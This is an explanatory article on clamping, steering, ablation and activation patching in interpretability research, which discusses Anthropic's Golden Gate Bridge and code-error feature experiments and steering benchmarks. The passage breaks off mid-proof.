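# Clamping in neural networks: what fixing internal activations shows about how a model works

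## What clamping is and how it is done

Clamping means holding some part of a neural network's internal activity at a chosen value while the network runs, whatever the input. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual, and the experimenter compares the output with that of an untouched run. In language models, the part held fixed is often a *feature*, a pattern of activity that researchers think represents a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a computer program. Clamping a Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its usual level led the model Claude 3 Sonnet to describe itself as the bridge.

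Clamping is a method in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. No one specifies in advance what the numbers inside a network represent, so researchers have to work it out after training. An *activation* is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. An *intervention* is any deliberate change to activations during a run. Clamping is one kind of intervention. It is closely related to steering, ablation and activation patching, but differs from them in ways that affect what an experiment can prove.

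### Why observation is not enough

Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. This shows what the feature responds to, but not whether the response matters. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and have no function. Later papers have adopted the clamping procedure from this Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

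A common cause can also produce the correlation. Suppose some activation is high whenever a model refuses a request. The activation may cause the refusal. But an earlier layer may have detected something else, such as a mention of a weapon, and this may separately raise the activation and trigger the refusal. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the use of causal inference in interpretability, describes this problem in general terms. It explains that observations alone fit both explanations equally well, and that an intervention can distinguish them. If the activation is a by-product, changing it by hand does not affect the refusals.

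Measurements suggest that, in practice, a feature's activity can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared how active each feature was with how much the output changed when they removed it, and found a correlation of only 0.12. Attribution, a gradient-based estimate of each feature's effect, correlated with the effect of removal at about 0.81. Two prompts are a small sample, but the gap is wide, and the most active features on those prompts were mostly not the ones that mattered most for the output.

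*Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from three text-to-speech systems. A simple classifier could tell slow speech from fast speech using the activations of almost any layer. But when the researchers altered the same quantity one layer at a time, the speaking rate changed only for layers in a band around the middle of the network, and hardly at all for those near the start. Many layers therefore contained information about speaking rate even though changing it there had little or no effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a similar split among features in language models. The features whose activations best matched a concept were relatively poor at pushing the model's text towards it, and scoring features by their effect on the output identified much better ones.

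The word "clamping" is older than interpretability research. *Voltage clamp techniques*, by Halliwell, Plant and colleagues, explains that physiologists use a voltage clamp, a device with a feedback amplifier, to hold the voltage across a cell's membrane at a set level while they measure the current of ions flowing through it. Most ion channels open and close according to the voltage, and the flow of ions in turn changes the voltage, so an experimenter who lets both vary has trouble separating cause from effect. *Kenneth Stewart Cole* (Huxley, 1996) traces the first such device to experiments that Cole and George Marmont began on the giant nerve fibre of the squid in the summer of 1947, and adds that Cole did not like the phrase. In neural networks, the term appears in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985), which describes networks of on-off units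 that settle into mutually compatible states. Clamping supplied the input to these networks. During training, the environment forced the "visible" units into particular states but never clamped the "hidden" ones. Interpretability researchers instead clamp hidden activity. Their purpose is closer to that of the physiologists, since they hold one variable fixed to learn how it affects the others.

### Tokens, layers and features

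A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. The model has a stack of layers, each of which reads the residual stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Information moves along the text through parts called attention heads, which also read from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

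The individual numbers in the residual stream rarely mean anything a person could name, so researchers look for meaning in directions instead. Their working hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors, and that the amount of that direction in a vector corresponds to how strongly the network is representing the concept. A further hypothesis, superposition, is that networks use more of these directions than the space has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular to one another. Because such directions are not exactly perpendicular, pushing the vector along one also pushes it slightly along many others.

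A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. It has two halves. The encoder takes a residual-stream vector x and computes an activation for each feature i in a large dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a vector and bᵢ a number, both learned in training, and ReLU turns negative results into zero, so that a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild x as a sum of feature directions dⱼ, each multiplied by its activation, plus a fixed vector b:

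SAE(x) = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ

Training penalises both the squared distance between x and SAE(x) and the total amount of feature activation. The second penalty leads the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few features. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

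The encoder vector wᵢ, which detects a feature, and the decoder direction dᵢ, which writes it, are separate sets of learned numbers and need not point in the same direction. Many different dictionaries can also do about equally well on the training objective. Joshi and colleagues therefore stress that a low error does not show that the SAE has found the units in which the model computes.

### Clamping a feature, step by step

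Templeton and colleagues clamp feature i to a value c as follows.

1. Run the model up to the layer on which they trained the SAE, and take the residual-stream vector x at a token position.
2. Pass x through the SAE, and record what the SAE fails to reproduce: error(x) = x − SAE(x).
3. In the list of feature activations, replace fᵢ(x) with c and leave the other entries alone. Decode the altered list.
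4. Add error(x) back. Call the result x′.
5. Run the remaining layers on x′ in place of x.

They do this at every token position and for every input, so the clamp stays on while the model writes its answer.

The procedure looks elaborate, but it reduces to one line. Decoding the altered list gives the old reconstruction with the old contribution of feature i taken out and a new one put in, which is SAE(x) − fᵢ(x) dᵢ + c dᵢ. Adding the error gives

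x′ = SAE(x) + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ + error(x)

and since SAE(x) + error(x) is just x,

**x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ**

The rest of the SAE's dictionary cancels out of the formula, leaving only the activation and direction of the one feature, so a poor reconstruction elsewhere does no direct harm. The rest cancels only because the experimenter keeps the error term. An experimenter who passed on only the SAE's reconstruction would also delete whatever the SAE had missed, up to 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet, and could not tell the effect of the clamp from the effect of the deletion.

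The value c may be negative. The encoder never outputs a negative activation, but the decoder can take one, and a negative c subtracts some of the feature's direction. Templeton and colleagues state c as a multiple of the highest activation they saw for that feature in the SAE's training data, so "clamped to 5" means five times the observed maximum. They typically tried values between −10 and 10. Interesting results usually required going outside the observed range. They guess that this is because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, so clamping it alone has to compensate for their absence. Values around 100 times the maximum made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

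Unlike steering, which adds a fixed amount of a direction, clamping adds an amount that depends on the feature's current activation. Suppose a feature has activation 0 at one token and 6 at another, in plain activation units rather than multiples of a maximum. Clamping it to 5 adds 5 units of dᵢ at the first token and subtracts 1 unit at the second, while steering by 5 adds 5 units at both.

| | Inactive token | Active token | Difference between them |
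|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Clamp to 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0 |
| Steer by 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 |

The clamp erases the difference between the tokens, so later layers can no longer use it if they relied on it, for example to determine which word in the sentence the concept applied to. Steering moves both values and keeps the difference. The clamp also lowered the feature's value on the active token, which an experimenter who thinks of a clamp to 5 as "switching the feature on" may not expect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) adds a direction instead of clamping because a clamp can suppress a feature in some contexts and amplify it in others, and an average over contexts then mixes opposite effects.

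Steering also has a weakness, because it keeps adding the same amount however high the activation already is. Verdini and colleagues compared steering and clamping using the same direction and nominal strength. In one system, steering towards slow speech left 92% of the generated recordings without an end, and a speech recogniser got 86% of the words wrong. With a clamp, every recording ended and the error rate was 8.6%, against 6.6% for untouched speech. They suggest that steering's additions accumulate because a speech model continues from its own earlier output, whereas a clamp's correction shrinks to zero once the activation reaches its target. At milder settings, neither method was consistently better across the three systems. Experimenters can therefore choose between them according to whether they need to control the activation's level or preserve its pattern, which steering does.

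### What the clamp leaves behind

Clamping a feature to c sets its value to c in the decoder's arithmetic, but running the altered vector x′ back through the encoder may give a different activation. The encoder has its own weights, so the result depends on the overlap wᵢ · dᵢ between the vector that detects the feature and the direction that writes it. Before the ReLU, the clamp shifts the encoder's sum by (c − fᵢ(x)) times this overlap.

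If the overlap is 0.8 and we again clamp to 5, the encoder then returns 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 at the active token. At the inactive token, suppose the feature was off because the sum inside the ReLU was −2. The clamp raises that sum to −2 + 5 × 0.8 = 2, so the encoder returns 2. Both results would be 5 only if the overlap were exactly 1 and the inactive token's sum before the clamp were exactly 0. Clamping the inactive token a second time would add another 5 − 2 = 3 units of the direction. If c is negative, the encoder can never return it, because its outputs are never negative.

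Verdini and colleagues avoid the mismatch by doing without an SAE. They take a direction v of length 1, found by comparing fast with slow speech, and measure how far the activation lies along it from a neutral point m, which is s(x) = (x − m) · v. Their clamp to a target t is

x′ = x + (t − s(x)) v

The clamp uses the same vector v to measure the activation and to change it. Since v · v = 1, measuring again after the clamp gives exactly t, so applying the clamp a second time changes nothing.

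The same overlap arises between different features. A clamp on feature i shifts the encoder's sum for any other feature j by (c − fᵢ(x)) times wⱼ · dᵢ, which is small when the directions are nearly perpendicular and large when they are close. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes how steering a feature in a crowded part of the dictionary also activates its neighbours, so that a weaker push is enough to produce a behaviour when those neighbours promote it too. Duan measured such side effects at a later layer, for 300 features in each of four models, and found that statistics taken before any intervention could partly predict them, although the best predictor differed between models. Even when an experimenter changes only one feature in the vector, later layers may therefore receive changes to several.

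### Steering, ablation and patching

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations, usually a direction v times a chosen strength α:

x′ = x + αv

The direction may come from an SAE's decoder or from the difference between average activations on two sets of examples, as in the speech experiments. Papers use the term "feature steering" for different procedures. Templeton and colleagues use it for their clamping procedure, as does *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which adopts that procedure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses it for adding a fixed multiple of the decoder direction. Anyone comparing results therefore has to check the formula in each paper.

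*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. For an SAE feature it is a clamp with c = 0:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

For a direction v of length 1 that does not come from an SAE, the experimenter subtracts the projection of x onto v, giving x′ = x − (x · v) v. To ablate a whole component, such as an attention head with output a, the experimenter replaces a with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on an unrelated input. The choice of replacement can change the result.

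*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one that the model itself computed on a different input. If a(s) is the activation on a source prompt s, and a(r) the activation on the prompt r that the experimenter wants to explain, then during the run on r

a(r) is replaced by a(s)

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with the corresponding saved one, and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this at each layer shows where information about the landmark affects the prediction. The source prompt determines what the experiment tests. If the source is instead the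 Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", only the language changes, so the same procedure locates where the model keeps track of language.

| Intervention | What takes the place of the natural value |
|---|---|
| Clamping | One constant, the same at every token and for every input |
| Steering | The natural value plus a constant |
| Ablation | Zero, an average, or the value on an unrelated input |
| Patching | The value that the model computed on a chosen other input |

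Patching has the advantage of inserting a value the model really produces. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it tends to disturb the network less than ablation does. It can be done in two directions. In *denoising*, the experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, on which the behaviour fails, and patches in an activation from the clean prompt. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it. In *noising*, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and patches in an activation from the corrupted one. If the behaviour fails, the original activation was necessary to maintain it.

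Noising and denoising can identify different components. If an output appears only when two components, A and B, both carry the right signal, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. Noising therefore finds both components and denoising finds neither. If the output appears when *either* component carries the right signal, restoring one is enough to bring the behaviour back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still produces the output. In that case, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda note that both arrangements can occur in real transformers, the design behind today's language models. A researcher who runs only one kind of test can therefore miss components, and which ones are missed depends on how the components combine, which the researcher doesn't know beforehand.

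### The choices in every experiment

Every one of these interventions leaves the experimenter with decisions about value, layer, position and outcome. Published studies make them very differently.

The size of a clamped value is meaningful only relative to the size of the model's activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) set its strengths according to the length of the residual-stream vector, which averaged about 1,577 in a Qwen model and 35 in a Llama model. A push of length 10, the largest the Llama model received, is over a quarter of the typical vector's length in that model but less than 1% in the Qwen model. The scale also varies within a model. The Qwen model's vectors averaged only about 840 on the tokens it generated, so a push of 1,000 was smaller than the typical vector while the model processed the prompt but larger while it generated text.

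A convenient choice of layer can easily be the wrong one. In the speech systems, classifiers did about equally well throughout the network, so their accuracy didn't indicate where an intervention would work. Verdini and colleagues had to try the layers in turn on a small set of recordings, and the best layer was near the middle of the network in all three systems. An experiment that finds no effect at one layer therefore shows little about the others.

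The choice of which tokens to clamp also matters. Templeton and colleagues clamp at every token, as does *Steering LLMs?*, which includes the marker that opens the text. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* intervenes only while the model generates, and Duan alters only the final token of each text. Clamping every token changes both how the model reads the question and how it answers. The experimenter may want this, but it makes it harder to tell which of the two produced a change.

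To judge the outcome, some researchers read the generated text and decide whether it fits the feature's label. Others have a second language model score it, count refusals, or measure changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. A narrow measure can mislead without a control. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering models along a feature connected with refusal increased refusals of harmful requests. But steering along a random feature cut refusals almost to zero, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. If someone had already labelled that random feature "willingness to help", the drop would have seemed to confirm the label. More likely, a strong enough push in almost any direction disrupts a behaviour that the model produces only when it is working normally. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* therefore compares its results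 with pushes of the same size along up to fifty randomly drawn directions.

### Four claims that clamping might support

A paper that reports a successful clamp may be asserting any of four things about a feature and a behaviour:

1. Setting the feature can change the behaviour.
2. The model uses the feature to produce the behaviour on ordinary inputs.
3. The behaviour depends on the feature.
4. The feature carries the content that its label names.

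Joshi and colleagues separate such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether an activation occurs together with refusal. The second covers interventions, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The highest covers counterfactuals, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. In their example, a successful intervention on refusal shows that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the place is "the refusal mechanism" or that the effect will hold for attacks nobody tried.

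Joshi and colleagues also checked how well published papers follow this rule. They marked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field, not to unreliable findings. Readers therefore have good reason to check which of the four claims a clamping result is meant to support.

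Clamping directly tests whether setting a feature can change a behaviour. To show that it can, researchers must compare the clamped run with an untouched run, over enough prompts to rule out luck, and with random directions of equal size, to rule out general disruption. Joshi and colleagues use the term "control handle" for what such an experiment establishes.

A feature that changes the output when clamped may play no part in the model's normal working. Suppose that on ordinary text a feature takes values between 0 and 6, its *natural range*, and that a later layer responds to it only above 8. Clamping the feature to 10 produces a large and repeatable change in the output. Yet the later layer does not respond to the feature on ordinary text, so removing it there would make no difference. The clamp has opened a *dormant pathway*, a route through the network that is inactive until an intervention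 activates it. To show that the model uses the feature, an experimenter needs evidence that it is active when the behaviour occurs and that changes within its natural range, such as patching in its value from a similar prompt, move the behaviour in the expected direction. Clamping the feature to five or ten times its maximum cannot supply that evidence.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a feature by taking the feature away. If the behaviour survives, it did not depend on the feature on those prompts, though the model may still have been using it. For example, if either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, the model may use the first on every ordinary run and the second only when the first is ablated. If the behaviour disappears, the replacement value may have been abnormal and damaged the network, so experimenters should check that unrelated abilities survive.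 When a behaviour does depend on a feature, some setting of the feature changes the behaviour, since ablation is itself a setting. The reverse does not hold, because getting refusals by clamping a feature upward does not show that refusals would stop without it.

Joshi and colleagues place this kind of necessity on the top rung because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input. This is easier to study in a network than in a patient, because the experimenter can run the same prompt again with one activation altered and everything before it identical. But rerunning the prompt can't settle what "without the feature" should mean. The activation could be set to zero, to an average or to its value from another prompt, and later parts of the network could be left free to respond to the change or held as they were. These choices define different counterfactuals, so a claim of dependence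 is only as definite as the choices it specifies.

The content of a feature is the hardest to establish, and an experiment can succeed on the other three counts without settling it. For example, a feature labelled "honesty" might actually track a formal, careful manner of writing. It would be active on sworn testimony and scientific corrections, so the label would fit its top examples. Clamping it up would make answers more careful and also more accurate, and ablating it would make them sloppier and less accurate. All of these results are consistent with the wrong label. Text that is honest or formal but not both, such as a careful, formal lie or a blunt admission in slang, would expose the mistake. Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence of this sort before anyone says that a model represents a concept. The effect should carry over to new kinds of text and be confined to the concept in question,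 and ideally the feature should play the same part in the model's computation as the concept plays in an explicit account of the task.

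## The Golden Gate Bridge and code-error features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Feature clamping became widely known in May 2024, when Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, and in the same week let the public talk to a version of the model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March 2024, is now several generations old, but later work still builds on the study. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, the study partly inspired Anthropic's research into whether models have anything like introspection.

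Templeton and colleagues were concerned that SAEs might well fail on a production model. Eight months earlier, Anthropic's researchers had used one to find readable features in a transformer with a single layer. To argue that the production model's features were genuine, Templeton and colleagues tried to establish two things about each feature they examined closely. *Specificity* means that when the feature is active, the concept in its label is reliably present in the text. *Influence on behaviour* means that intervening on the feature produces behaviour that fits the label.

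*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested specificity by sampling about 1,000 activations of each feature and having another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the feature's label fitted the text. Scores ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly picks out the text). The features were chosen for their simple labels, which made scoring easier, and the paper warns that they are not typical of the dictionary.

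Such scoring cannot show whether a feature influences the output, so the researchers also had to set the feature themselves. They had written the labels by looking only at texts that activated the features, and they then clamped the bridge feature on a prompt that did not activate it. This let them test whether the label predicted outputs they had not used to write it.

### The bridge

The bridge feature comes from the largest of the three dictionaries. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge, in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek.

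Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum observed activation. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports the best-known result. When asked about its physical form, Claude would ordinarily reply that it had none because it was an AI model. With the feature clamped, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described the bridge as its body.

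The public version, Golden Gate Claude, was online for 24 hours. Anthropic reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model would typically recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic says it neither added a hidden instruction to the prompt nor retrained the model, so the change came from the activations alone. People outside the company could also ask their own questions, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to one lucky prompt. But the demonstration did not compare the bridge feature with other features or with random directions of the same size.

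These results still leave room to doubt the feature's label. The feature's direction might merely raise the probability of words such as "bridge" and "San Francisco". Once a few of those words had appeared, the model would continue on the same subject, as it does with any text, and the result would look much like Golden Gate Claude. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out that a strong enough intervention can force the model towards the same output whatever the prompt, and that such an effect is trivially easy to describe. They therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far each one shifts the model's output probabilities. Golden Gate Claude had not reached that extreme, since it still responded to the question about the $10 and still wrote a story when asked for one, but its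 behaviour was broad enough to fit several accounts of what the feature does.

### Errors in code

The code-error feature gave the researchers a more precise test, partly because they had tested its label more thoroughly. They began with a short Python function that adds two numbers, in which the variable "right" is misspelled as "rihgt". The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried the same bug in C and Scheme, and the feature was active there too. They also tested whether it detected misspellings in general by putting "rihgt" into walking directions in English, where the feature was inactive. Other code errors, such as division by zero and invalid arguments, also activated it. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them, and suspected that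 other features cover other kinds.

None of this showed that the feature affects anything, as Templeton and colleagues say themselves. They then ran three clamping experiments.

In one experiment, researchers gave the model the correct version of the function, followed by a call to add 1 and 2, and clamped the code-error feature to 3 times its maximum activation. The model invented an error message that Python could not add two integers, which is a basic operation in the language.

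In another experiment, the prompt contained the misspelt version of the function, and the unmodified model correctly predicted an error message about the unknown name "rihgt". With the feature clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model instead predicted 3, the value the function would have returned without the bug.

They then repeated this negative clamp after adding to the prompt `>>>`, the symbol Python displays where the user types a new line of code. The model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, called it, and gave the answer 3. Templeton and colleagues call this result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt.

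These runs are better evidence than the bridge example because they both produce an error where there was none and remove an existing one. They also test a narrow prediction. A clamp that merely disturbed the model might well produce a spurious error message, but it would be unlikely to produce a corrected function and the right sum.

The code in the 3× run contained no error for the feature to detect, so the response came from the clamp rather than the prompt. The bridge run has the same advantage. The two negative runs began with code that activates the feature without clamping, so they come closer to testing what the model does with the feature on ordinary text.

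The simpler of the negative runs leaves open another explanation: the feature might represent "an error message comes next" and not "this code contains an error", since the two nearly always occur together in a Python session. If the clamp suppressed only the prediction of an error message, the model would produce the next most likely continuation, which is 3. The rewritten function is the most delicate of the three results, but it best separates the two explanations. The model was producing code there, so a weaker prediction of error messages is harder to connect to the corrected spelling.

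Templeton and colleagues also compared the feature with a steering vector, which they built from only one or two examples with the concept and one or two without it. They adjusted the vector's strength by hand. For code errors, clamping the feature usefully changed the model's behaviour, but adding the vector did not. This makes it less likely that any error-related change to that layer's activations would have worked. However, the comparison did not include random directions, and they caution that vectors built from more examples might work as well as features or better.

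### Addition

A third feature is active on the names of functions that perform addition. When the researchers defined a function called "bar", the feature was active on its name if the function added its inputs but not if it multiplied them. The result was the same when "bar" contained no arithmetic and instead called another function that added or multiplied, so the feature tracks what a function does more closely than a search for plus signs would.

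In the clamping experiment, the model had to give the output of a function that multiplies its two inputs, here 1 and 2. Without clamping, it answered 2. With the addition feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Because 1 × 2 and 1 + 2 give different results, the wrong answer shows which operation the model substituted, whereas a general loss of competence could have produced any number.

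Runs without clamping also provide some evidence of this feature's role. When the model had to execute a block of code that actually involved addition, the feature was among the ten with the strongest attributions. Attribution only estimates a feature's effect, but it does so at the feature's normal activation level rather than one imposed by a clamp.

### How far outside the ordinary range

The clamped values were 10, 3, −5 and 5 times the maximum activation, all outside the observed range. The researchers suspected they needed such values because the clamp leaves related features unchanged.

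When the model reads the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge feature is the most active, but four others are nearly as active. One responds to the word "bridge" in many languages, one to phrases containing "Golden Gate", one to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Clamping raises only the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whereas a real mention of the bridge raises all five.

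That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Clamping the whole group to ordinary values would have tested it. The alternative is that the extreme values activated pathways that are normally inactive.

The researchers found a useful strength for each feature by trial and error. It varied between features but was always well below 100 times the maximum activation, a level that produced nonsense. This method leaves room for selection bias, because someone who tries many strengths and keeps the one with the most striking output will tend to find outputs that fit the label. The risk is greater for the bridge feature, where many different replies would have counted as a success, than for the addition feature, where only one wrong answer would have.

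### Naming a feature after its strongest activations

Robert Huben, a researcher who had worked on sparse autoencoders with another team, raised a different objection, about the features' names, in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* in June 2024. The bridge feature is named for the texts that activate it most. But most of its activity is weak, and by the study's own scoring, the text at a median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. Huben estimated by eye from the published graph that the name fits less than 10% of the times the feature is active. He compared it to naming water "the drowning liquid", after something it does only in extreme cases.

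Huben accepts that the study and the public demonstration showed what the feature does at very high levels, but he worries about relying on the feature's name for other purposes. If an engineer set a system to shut down whenever its code-error feature became active, weak activations on correct code would cause constant false alarms. Raising the threshold would let some real errors through. An experimenter who only clamps the feature upward would not encounter this problem.

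Templeton and colleagues had already reported that their features become less specific as activation weakens, and they list several possible causes without deciding between them. The strength of an activation may reflect the model's confidence, or weak activations may be responses to related ideas. The SAE may separate features imperfectly, or features that are not quite perpendicular may interfere with one another. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. Their main defence is that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour, and that rounding the smallest ones down to zero can improve specificity without much harm to the SAE's reconstruction.

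A commenter who had worked with Huben made a similar reply and proposed weighting each activation by its strength instead of counting them all equally. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a feature has 100 activations, of which 90 have strength 1 and are unrelated to the bridge, and 10 have strength 20 and are about the bridge. The name fits 10% of the activations but 69% of the total strength (200 of 290).

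The same commenter conceded that weak activations still have some effect on the model's predictions, and added that a concept such as a code error might also exist as a combination of weak activations in several other features. The commenter cited the negative clamp as evidence against this possibility, since the model no longer reported the bug. The comment describes that run as an ablation, but the clamp changed the feature much more than an ablation would. If M is the feature's observed maximum and a is its activation at a token where it is active, ablation lowers the feature by a, while clamping it to −5M lowers it by 5M + a. Since a is at most M on the data used to set that maximum, the clamp lowers the feature at least six times as much. It also lowers the feature on tokens where it was inactive, which ablation would leave unchanged. So large a change could outweigh the effect of other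 features that still represented the bug.

Huben suggested a compromise in which a feature counts as off until it reaches about half its maximum activation. The label then fits much better, but features count as active on less text, and he noted that the study did not report how much less. Changing how researchers choose labels does not solve the problem either. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the top examples describe strong activations well but fail on weaker ones, while labels written from the whole range can become too vague to be useful.

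The replies adequately defend the clamping results, which depend only on what the feature does when it is strongly active. They give less support to the idea that the feature's name describes its ordinary role. Clamping cannot settle whether it does either, because it replaces the feature's normal mix of weak and strong activity with a single constant.

### From changing behaviour to explaining it

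Templeton and colleagues call the results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses its features. Anthropic likewise concludes in its announcement that the features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and acts on it. The evidence better supports a more cautious statement later in the announcement, that knowing the representations does not tell researchers how the model uses them and that they still had to find the circuits in which the features take part.

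Of the four claims a clamping result might support, the study firmly supports only one, that setting a feature can change a behaviour. It gives selected examples for all three features but doesn't measure how often the effect occurs. The attributions give some evidence that the model uses the addition feature on ordinary inputs. The evidence is weaker for the code-error feature, which is active on real bugs but was clamped to extreme values. Clamping the bridge feature adds no evidence about its use on ordinary inputs.

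The evidence for what each feature represents is also uneven. For code errors and addition, the researchers looked for cases that would distinguish their label from the alternatives, such as a misspelling outside code or a function that adds only by calling another function. The bridge feature's label relies more heavily on the examples that activate it most strongly. To test whether a behaviour depends on a feature, Templeton and colleagues set features to zero, but they did so on two other prompts, about a man who wants to be alone and about a basketball player. It remained unknown whether Claude would have overlooked the misspelt "rihgt" with its code-error feature switched off.

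## Whether feature labels predict effects across many features

Templeton and colleagues chose which features to clamp from dictionaries with millions of entries, so their results don't show how often a feature's label predicts the effect of clamping it. To measure that, researchers need a definition of a successful prediction that applies to any feature.

### Success and coherence

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. The *intervention success rate* is how often raising a feature makes the concept in its label appear in the model's text. The *coherence-intervention tradeoff* is how much coherence the text loses as that rate rises. The second measure is needed because a clamp that only makes the model repeat the word "yoga" could still have a high success rate. They had a language model score coherence, meaning grammar,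 consistency and relevance to the prompt, and found that its scores agreed well with human ratings.

The researchers tested ten simple topics, including chess, coffee and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts in four models. A text counted as a success if it contained the topic's name, so this sentence from Gemma-2-2B with a yoga feature raised counts: "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree."

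Editing with SAE features took much larger changes to the activations than editing with the *logit lens*, a method that uses the model's own output matrix to translate between internal vectors and vocabulary words. No method did as well as asking the model in the prompt to talk about the topic. Two details of the design put SAEs at a disadvantage. The researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction without adding back its error, which altered the activations even before they raised a feature. They also measured success by looking for a word in the output, which favours the logit lens because its edits push directly towards a word. The researchers attribute the weak SAE results to faulty labels. One feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes tracked beans and coffee beans instead, so raising it produced mentions of coffee only some of the time.

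AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025, extended such comparisons to 500 concepts at each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B, with one SAE feature for each concept. A language model rates every steered text 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any rating makes the score zero. A fluent, helpful answer with no trace of the concept therefore gets 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* lists the benchmark's results:

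| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (directions trained with labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

*Steering LLMs?* argues that prompting is an unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection matters little to someone who only wants to control a model, but for testing labels, the difference between averages is a more informative comparison. It is the simplest steering method in the table, and it scored well above the SAE features at layer 20, so that layer contained a better direction for the same concepts.

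### The same observations, different effects

The labels in both studies came from the texts that activate each feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this kind of evidence can be compatible with any effect an intervention might have.

Suppose three networks compute the same activation, which has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero on every natural input. The networks output x₁, x₁ + 100x₂ and x₁ − 100x₂. Their outputs agree on every natural input, so no correlation, classifier or list of top examples drawn from those inputs can tell them apart. But adding 1 to x₂ leaves the first network's output unchanged, raises the second's by 100 and lowers the third's by 100.

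The general proof has the same form. Let F(H) be the output as a function of the activations H, and let V be the space spanned by the differences between natural activations. Take any vector ζ perpendicular to V, and any natural activation h, and define

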